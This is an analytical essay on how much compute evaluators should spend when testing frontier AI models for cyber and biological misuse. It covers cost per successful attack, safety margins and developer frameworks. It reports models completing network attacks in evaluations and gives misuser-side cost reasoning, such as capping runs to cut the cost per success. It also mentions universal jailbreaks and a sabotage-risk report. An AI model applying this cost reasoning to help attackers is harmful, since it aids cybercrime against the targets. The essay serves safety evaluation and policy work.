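In one of Irregular's challenges, a leading model had to exploit a mistake in how encryption was used. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at \$3.81 per run, so a success cost about \$224. In another, the model had to exploit a publicly known flaw and spread through a network. It succeeded in about 4% of runs, at \$40.18 per run, or \$965 per success. Irregular would treat both challenges as practically solved.

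The successful network runs cost only \$7.15 on average because the model stopped once it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 turns. If no successful run cost more than \$15, someone misusing the model could stop every run at \$15 and pay about \$350 per success instead of \$965.

The cost per success eventually rises with the cap because of spending on failed runs. This rise is the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve that AISI and Irregular both found on their difficult challenges.

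The table shows the curve for the imaginary model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The calculation assumes that tokens cost \$1 per million, that the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget, and that a run ends only when it succeeds or reaches the cap.

| Cap (tokens) | Success rate per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3% | \$54 |
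| 3 million | 8% | \$36 |
| 10 million | 17% | \$51 |
| 50 million | 30% | \$129 |

Successes are cheapest with a cap of about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. A developer that tested at this cap and required stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate would clear the model, even though a misuser who could retry would need only \$36 for a success. The lowest cost per success is useful for judging whether misusers could afford one, but the cap that gives it is a poor choice for a test whose threshold is a success rate. A misuser who gets only one try would also pay for the longer run.

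When a model never succeeds, Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping. That sum gives a lower limit on the cost of a success. As calculated earlier, the success rate after *n* failures is probably below 3/*n*, so a success probably costs at least a third of the total spent. If an evaluator spent \$10,000 without a success, a success probably costs at least about \$3,300, but if the evaluator stopped after \$2, the lower limit is only about 67 cents. Both limits apply only to the scaffold and cap the evaluator used.

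To find the point at which hiring an expert becomes cheaper than running a model, an evaluator needs a price for the expert. At an assumed \$150 an hour, an expert would charge \$3,000 for The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack. A 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about \$85, so a model at that price costs less per success than the expert if it completes the attack more than about 3% of the time. For GLM-5.2, which The Decoder puts at roughly \$46 per attempt, the threshold is about 1.5%. The comparison assumes that the expert always succeeds and would charge a criminal the normal rate, and both assumptions make the expert look too cheap.

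Irregular says its measure works best for criminals who attack many systems, can retry and lose little by failing. A state-backed group that wants to enter one monitored network unnoticed cares more about succeeding within a few attempts than about the cost of each attempt.

### The argument for large budgets

The case for testing a model with a large budget rests on four premises:

1. Success rises with the budget.
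2. Some misuser could spend that much during the model's life.
3. That misuser could turn the extra attempts into harm.
4. Missing a danger costs more than a false alarm.

Success levels off early on some tasks, as it did on HealthBench, and critics of the first premise can cite these tasks. Past that point, a larger budget uses up days that evaluators could spend on more tasks or a better scaffold. But evaluators can't know that success has leveled off until they test with a larger budget. They can usually run this check, because giving one task in ten ten times the budget takes at most as much compute as the original test.

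An evaluator should take the sample for this check from tasks the model failed at the smaller budget. Models first solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with more than 10 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in its suite of 71. A random sample of seven would miss all six about half the time.

The second premise faces a harder objection. Someone can always spend more, but a group with \$1 million for tokens could hire skilled people instead. If an attack costs that much with the model, a group that can pay for it could probably have carried it out without the model, so testing at that budget would reveal a danger that hardly depends on the model.

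But tokens have some advantages over people. An expert may refuse, ask for a share or go to the police, and nobody can hire a thousand experts for one weekend. These advantages matter most in biology, where few experts would help with a weapon, and less in ordinary cybercrime, where skilled help is easier to find. A hired biologist, however, could also do laboratory work that tokens can't buy.

Prices also change while a model is in use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens. At those rates, 50 million tokens cost \$560 if nine tenths are input, before any discount for text the model rereads. Most individuals could not afford a thousand full-length runs at that price, but they could if it fell tenfold. Irregular also found that successful runs cost substantially less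 with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even at the same price per token, though Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

The hired-expert objection therefore supports a high ceiling on the budget. An assessment can stop increasing the budget once using the model costs more than the alternatives, provided the developer calculates that cost from the lowest token price it expects during the model's life rather than the price on release day.

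The third premise holds for much of hacking, where a misuser can see whether an exploit worked. It is weaker in biology, because a novice with 300 plans may have no way to tell which one is good. Evaluators should change how they score a large budget in that case, but they should still grant it, because a misuser who can't check answers can benefit from one long run in which the model searches the literature and corrects itself. Evaluators can score the answer the model settles on in that run. If they instead draw many answers and count the best, they assume the misuser can pick out the best answer as well as the graders can.

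The fourth premise compares the cost of stronger safeguards, *F*, with the loss they would prevent, *L*. If *q* is the chance that the loss happens without them, the safeguards are worth having when *q* is greater than *F*/*L*. With *F* at \$500 million and *L* at \$200 billion, a loss that falls within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, any chance above 0.25% is enough.

But false alarms also do harm. Safeguards that block attackers also block some security researchers and biologists. If every new model crosses a threshold because testers spent heavily on it, the threshold no longer shows which models need the most care. Developers can reduce this harm by loosening safeguards that later prove unnecessary, whereas they can't recall published weights. The premise still doesn't justify unlimited budgets, because each tenfold increase reveals dangers that fewer people can afford to exploit,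 so *q* shrinks while *F* stays about the same.

A missed danger also leaves defenders without a warning. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that specialists spent five months building Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, and that AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time. OpenAI's newest models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to reassess their resilience now. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes and given no such warning.

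### Many misusers with little money

A test that reports only a high-budget result can hide how little compute a model needs. Suppose two models both succeed 80% of the time with 100 million tokens, but with 1 million tokens the first succeeds 40% of the time and the second 2%. The high-budget result makes them look equally dangerous, even though anyone with a few dollars could misuse the first.

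If *n*ⱼ misusers each have budget *t*ⱼ and make one attempt that succeeds with probability *S*(*t*ⱼ), the expected number of successes is the sum of *n*ⱼ*S*(*t*ⱼ) over all budget levels. For example, ten thousand people with \$10 each and a 1% success rate would carry out 100 successful attacks on average, while ten well-funded groups with a 90% success rate would carry out nine. Those nine might do far more damage, so the counts alone don't show which set of attackers matters more. But an assessment that considered only large budgets would miss most of the successful attacks.

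Irregular thinks AI may change cybercrime most by letting people without the skill for complex attacks run them on many targets at once. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) similarly calls tests with generous budgets useful but incomplete, and compares security agents at fixed levels of cost. Evaluators can address both concerns by publishing the whole curve of capability against budget, which takes little extra compute.

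### An open-weight model with strong cyber skills

The four standards lead to different budgets for different models. The first case is an open-weight model that sometimes completes a long network attack, as Kimi K3 did in one of ten attempts.

The product standard hardly applies, because anyone who downloads the model sets their own spending limit and can remove the safeguards. The standard based on the relevant misuser doesn't narrow the budget much, since anyone can use the model, including groups as capable as the Code's ten professionals with €1 million. At \$46 per 100-million-token attempt, \$1 million would buy more than 21,000 attempts.

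The developer should raise the budget until the success rate levels off or an attack costs more than hiring someone to do it. Cost is a poor reason to stop earlier when the model is cheap. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost \$1.19 per 100 million tokens in AISI's tests, so ten attempts of a billion tokens each would cost about \$120. The developer also needs to allow for better scaffolds. The Decoder notes that AISI's results may slightly understate what open models can do, because AISI didn't tune its tests for them.

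A developer might argue that a new release adds no danger because misusers already have a similar open-weight model for free. This is fair if the two models perform alike at large budgets as well as small ones. If the new model improves faster as the budget grows, a comparison at 2 million tokens would miss the difference. Several developers could also each release a model slightly stronger than the last and truthfully call the step small, while the total danger grew a great deal.

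### A monitored service whose output a novice can't check

Suppose a company sells access to a closed model that can help plan the production of a biological weapon. The company can close accounts, and it is most worried about misuse by a novice who can't tell a good protocol from a bad one.

The company has to answer two questions, and each needs its own budget. To decide whether the model needs strong safeguards, it should test the model with the safeguards off, because they could hide the dangerous capabilities that make them necessary. To decide whether its safeguards are good enough, it should test the product as shipped against someone as persistent as a real misuser, who may have months to rephrase requests and open new accounts.

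Making many attempts matters less in the test without safeguards than it does in hacking. Evaluators could give the model one long run with search and scientific software, or give a novice several weeks with the model, and score only the protocol that the model or novice chooses. They should lengthen the run until the chosen protocol stops improving. They should also report how often a single answer is right, because a novice doesn't need to check a model that is right most of the time.

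The price of alternatives is hard to use as a limit here, because a novice may be unable to hire an expert at any price, and the model may then remain the cheaper route however much compute it uses. The practical limit is the company's ability to notice and ban the misuser. That protection may not last, so a small budget based on it needs regular review.

### What developers disclose

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' public reports with Appendix 3.2. The institute's entry on elicitation is "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each disclosed something about attempts, tokens or time. The table combines those entries with figures for newer models.

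| Model | Test | Disclosed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Long-form virology | 5 attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Cyber tasks | Flexible token limits |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges | 12 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Cyber tasks | 10 to 50 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Reverse engineering of software | Results for 1 and 4 attempts |
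| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Biology exercise with people | 16 hours |

The number of attempts is hard to interpret without the budget for each one. Twelve attempts could use up to 24 million tokens if each were capped at 2 million, or 600 million if each were capped at 50 million. AISI wants evaluators to publish token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits together. Irregular says system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, typically give success rates with little or no analysis of cost. It names two exceptions. Anthropic reported the average cost per trial for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and OpenAI reported the average cost per success for GPT-5.2 on Irregular's challenges.

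Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on machine-learning research tasks, comparing 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both options total about 32 hours, so the comparison shows whether many short runs do better than fewer long ones in the same total time. The same design would be useful in cyber tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now far behind Google's best model, Gemini 4, so its results are weak evidence about current risks.

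OpenAI's newer figures show why results for several attempts are worth publishing. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports such results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%, so many of its failures were on tasks it could rarely or never solve. Astra, by contrast, solved more than 90% of the tasks it had failed at first. First-attempt scores alone would not have shown this difference.

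OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by the capability threshold they help to assess (High or Critical) and has a separate group of tests for the Critical cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI could show readers which standard it applied by stating the misuser and budget it assumed for each group.

To test Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the other. But no report scored above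 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic concluded that the model stayed below its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. The 16-hour limit makes that harder to judge, because someone with several weeks to misuse the model might improve a plan that scored 3, or might find that its flaws could not be fixed.

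## Treating the budget as part of a safety margin

To allow for what a 16-hour exercise or a 50-million-token run would miss, a developer can require results well below the level it regards as dangerous. This gap is a safety margin, which the developer can measure in test points, training compute, months or tokens.

### Four kinds of margin

| Margin | Example | Main error it allows for |
|---|---|---|
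| Score | Treat 30% as a warning when 40% is dangerous | Noisy results, or test tasks that are harder than a real attack |
| Effective compute | Test again before effective compute has grown fourfold | Growth in ability between tests as training continues |
| Calendar time | Test again within six months | Better prompts, tools and scaffolds that appear after a test |
| Inference budget | Require the model to stay below the threshold with several times the tokens a misuser is likely to use | Misusers who spend more than the testers expected |

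These margins can't replace one another. A model that stays on sale for a year without further training uses up none of its margin in effective compute, even if tokens get cheaper and scaffolds improve. A margin in tokens doesn't help if the test suite leaves out the attack the model is best at.

Score and budget margins overlap because, when scores rise with the number of tokens used, each extra point corresponds to some increase in tokens. If a model gains 12 points with each tenfold increase, as on FrontierMath, a margin of 10 points allows for nearly seven times the budget. If it gains only 5 points, the same margin allows for 100 times the budget. A fixed score margin therefore allows for a smaller increase in budget on tasks where extra tokens raise scores faster.

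### How developers' frameworks have used margins

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, asked for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous capability. Anthropic had to test at every fourfold increase, so a model that had only just passed one test would still need at least 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold when the next test was due. Anthropic also had to retest after three months of improvements made after training.

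In an October 2024 note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, because it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with the techniques it had.

Anthropic dropped the figure that month, along with a rule on using 1% of compute for elicitation. Testers now had to match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. The fourfold interval remained, but the time limit rose from three months to six because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their methods. A longer time limit needs a larger margin. If improvements after training have the same effect as doubling the budget every three months, a six-month margin has to cover a factor of four.

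Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, contains no numeric buffer. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

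Two of the new thresholds do mention resources, however. The one for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The one for automated AI research can be met by models that replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times a competitive cost. An evaluator can work out a test budget from figures like these.

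Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps a safety buffer but doesn't specify its size. For each critical capability level, the company sets an alert threshold meant to flag when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert. Its testers also aim to use appropriate scaffolds and inference compute, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. The corresponding sentence in an earlier version of the framework mentioned scaffolding but not inference compute.

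OpenAI relies on tiers, and under the rules quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A High rating can therefore serve as a warning that Critical may come next, but it doesn't show how far away Critical is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't detail the capability tests, which makes it hard for an outsider to calculate a margin. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to the framework in August, but these concern monitoring, alignment and security rather than test budgets.

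METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains a safety-margin clause that developers could adopt. The margin for each risk has to allow for improvements after the evaluation, testers' failure to bring out the model's full ability, and misusers who get around the safeguards. It also has to be larger if the developer can't find qualified outside evaluators. The clause has no numbers, but METR's separate rule for budgets is that testers should run agents until performance starts to level off or the run costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task. A developer could also specify a budget, larger than the one tested, up to which the model must stay below the threshold.

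### A worked budget margin

The imaginary model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million gains about 17.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase, if its success rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget. Suppose the developer regards 40% as dangerous. If *S* is the score at the tested budget, *θ* the threshold and *v* the gain per tenfold increase, the budget margin is

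*m* = 10^((*θ* − *S*)/*v*).

Here *m* is 10^(10/17.9), or about 3.6, so the model would reach the threshold at about 181 million tokens. At an exchange rate of 1.4, this increase in tokens is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 2.5, less than the fourfold interval in Anthropic's old policy.

The table shows how quickly ordinary changes could use up this margin if a misuser can afford exactly 50 million tokens per attempt when the model is released.

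| Change after the test | Tokens needed to reach 40% | Tokens the misuser can afford | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 181 million | 50 million | 3.6 |
| Token price halves | 181 million | 100 million | 1.8 |
| New scaffold needs half as many tokens | 91 million | 50 million | 1.8 |
| Both of these | 91 million | 100 million | 0.9 |
| New scaffold adds 10 points at every budget | 50 million | 50 million | 1.0 |
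| Curve turns out to gain 25 points per tenfold increase beyond 50 million | 126 million | 50 million | 2.5 |

A halved price and a somewhat better scaffold are together enough to take this misuser past the threshold, although neither would be enough alone.

The margin also has to start from the right budget. At \$1 per million tokens, 50 million tokens cost \$50 and 181 million cost \$181. Someone who can spend \$500 on one attempt can already buy 500 million tokens, at which the straight line predicts a 48% success rate, so for that person there was no margin even on the day of release. A developer who reports a margin of 3.6 above the tested budget has shown how far the curve is from the threshold. To show that misusers will stay below the threshold, the developer also has to compare the 181 million tokens with the most that a relevant misuser could use.

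### Sizing a margin for the time a model is available

A \$50 limit is more realistic for a gang that attacks thousands of companies and can spend only a little on each. Suppose that each year the price of tokens falls to a third and new scaffolds halve the number of tokens needed. The gang can then do six times as much with the same money each year, so after *T* years the developer has to allow for a factor of 6^*T*.

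At that rate, a margin of 3.6 lasts about eight and a half months. If a new round of tests takes one month and stronger safeguards take another two, the developer has to start testing within about five and a half months of release. The rates in this example are assumptions, but a developer can replace them with rates from its own records. METR suggests using historical precedent to allow for weak elicitation, so a developer could check how far outsiders later improved on its past test results and how long that took.

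A developer who expects to sell the model for two years can either require a much larger margin at the start or plan to test again during that time. Repeated testing is usually better for a service, because the developer learns how prices and scaffolds have changed. It works only if the developer is willing to restrict the model when a later test goes badly.

### When to test again

Most of the triggers in developers' frameworks concern changes to the model. Google DeepMind considers a new full assessment when it believes that a later version's meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. METR's example includes lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each later phase of training, and before the developer gives the model new tools. It requires a full assessment after a material change to the model's capabilities,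 how people can use it, or the assumptions behind the risk decision.

A budget margin can shrink even if the developer changes nothing. METR's rule on assumptions could cover this, provided the developer has written its assumptions down. The developer in the worked example could record that it assumed \$1 per million tokens, \$50 per attempt and its own scaffold, then test again if:

- the price of tokens halves
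- a public scaffold gets better results than the developer's own with the same number of tokens
- the provider raises its limits on how much or how long customers can run the model
- outsiders get the model to complete a task that it failed in the developer's tests
- an investigation of real misuse finds attackers spending more than \$50 per attempt.

A developer can watch for some of these through the monitoring METR recommends, which includes checking public leaderboards and looking for signs of the model in known malware. It's harder to learn how much compute attackers use when they run a downloaded model on their own machines.

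Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call to the model, and run dangerous capability tests at that maximum. This would give regulators a clear trigger for retesting, since a provider that raised the maximum would need new results. However, the declared figure would not limit the total compute used on a task, because, as Caparelli Piochi notes, an agent can make hundreds of calls during one task. Providers would also have to test long runs of many calls.

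### Published weights and services

If a later test shows that the safety margin is gone, a provider that hosts the model can tighten filters, lower usage limits or withdraw the model. METR's example framework commits the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risk has become unacceptable. A developer that has published the weights can't do this, so a new test would mainly help defenders prepare.

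The difference affects how low a score has to be at release. Suppose again that the gang can do six times as much each year for the same money. If the provider of a service tests every six months, it has to allow for about 2.4 times the budget, which adds 7 points on the example's curve. If the threshold is 40%, the model could therefore score up to about 33% with 50 million tokens. If a developer publishes the weights and expects misusers to want the model for two years, it has to allow for 36 times the budget, which adds 28 points, so the model could score no more than about 12%. Over three years the allowance would be 42 points, which is more than the threshold itself, so no score would be low enough.

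These figures assume, perhaps wrongly, that the curve keeps the same slope far beyond the tested budget. The period also depends on other models, because the old model adds little danger once people can download a much better one. Google DeepMind accounts for this by considering what similar public models can do, and its framework allows it to publish weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

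A service keeps its advantage only while the provider controls the weights. If someone steals them, the provider is in much the same position as a developer that published them, so the margin for a service depends partly on its security.

### Objections to large margins

One objection is that cautious assumptions multiply. Suppose a developer is unsure about future prices, future scaffolds, misusers' budgets and the slope of the curve. For each, it sees a 5% chance that the effect will be equivalent to more than tripling the budget it already expects. If it allows a factor of three for all four, the total margin is a factor of 81, or about 34 points on the example's curve.

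But all four are unlikely to turn out that badly at once. If the errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centred on the developer's best guess, there is only a 5% chance that their combined effect will exceed a factor of 9. A factor of 9 is worth about 17 points. The right margin may lie between 9 and 81, because the errors probably aren't fully independent. A team that underestimates how quickly scaffolds will improve may also underestimate how much attackers are willing to spend on them. The developer should combine the uncertainties once, at the end. If it also lowers the score threshold to allow for weak elicitation, it may count the same error twice.

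A large margin can also mean that every new model triggers the alert. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning preset tests in 2024, saying they could be overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern. At Google DeepMind, an alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If the company finds that the model is still far from the critical level, it can adjust the alert threshold. This keeps alerts useful, but a developer under pressure to release a model could use the same freedom to change the threshold after seeing the model's score. It would help if developers published in advance what kind of evidence would justify a change.

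Critics can also fairly say that a figure such as 3.6 is falsely precise. If the true success rate at 50 million tokens were 33% instead of 30%, the margin would be only 2.2, and if it were 27%, the margin would be 6.7. An error of 3 percentage points could easily arise by chance in 355 runs, and the calculation doesn't allow for a bend in the curve.

This is a good reason to publish a range, such as 2 to 7, but a weaker reason to publish no figure. A developer that describes a model as "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, in the words of Anthropic's 2025 policy, also relies on an estimate of the distance, which outsiders can't check unless the developer states it.

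### Assuming that the capability is present

A developer can avoid arguing over the size of a margin by treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its policy allowed it to release a model that was sufficiently far from every threshold. It could also release a model that had crossed a threshold if stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, were in place.

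Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 in the weapon-acquisition trial was about 10% below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. To release the model with ordinary safeguards, the company would have had to argue that this gap was large enough to allow for the small number of participants, the two-day limit, and anything a misuser might learn over several months. Anthropic could not rule out the danger, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards include filters that block hazardous requests, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights.

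OpenAI and Google took the same precautionary approach with ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to METR. METR's example framework treats a model with similar scores on biology tests as having reached the dangerous tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer that wants weaker safeguards. Active Site's laboratory trial had so few successes that it would be a weak basis for overturning the presumption.

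As a precaution, OpenAI announced tighter controls on Astra on 7 August 2026, before it knew whether the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after further tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. One correct decision doesn't show how often such precautions would prove unnecessary.

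Precaution has drawbacks even when the model really is dangerous. OpenAI, for example, expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks not directly related to cybersecurity.

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, similar to the analysis its policy required for models above the threshold. A developer could do the same for misuse by preparing and testing stronger safeguards while it still believes a model doesn't need them.

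A developer that assumes the capability is present still has to choose a budget. It has to show that its safeguards would hold against a persistent misuser, so it must decide how long that person would keep trying. For its biological tier, METR's example requires the developer to verify that thousands of hours of attempts can't produce a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards. A group that could spend ten times as long might still find one.

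The developer also has to show that the model is below the next risk tier, with a safety margin. The European Union's Code requires developers to define at least one tier that their model has not reached.

Precautionary treatment leaves few options for a developer that wants to publish a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards. METR's example framework rules out open release for any model at its biological tier.
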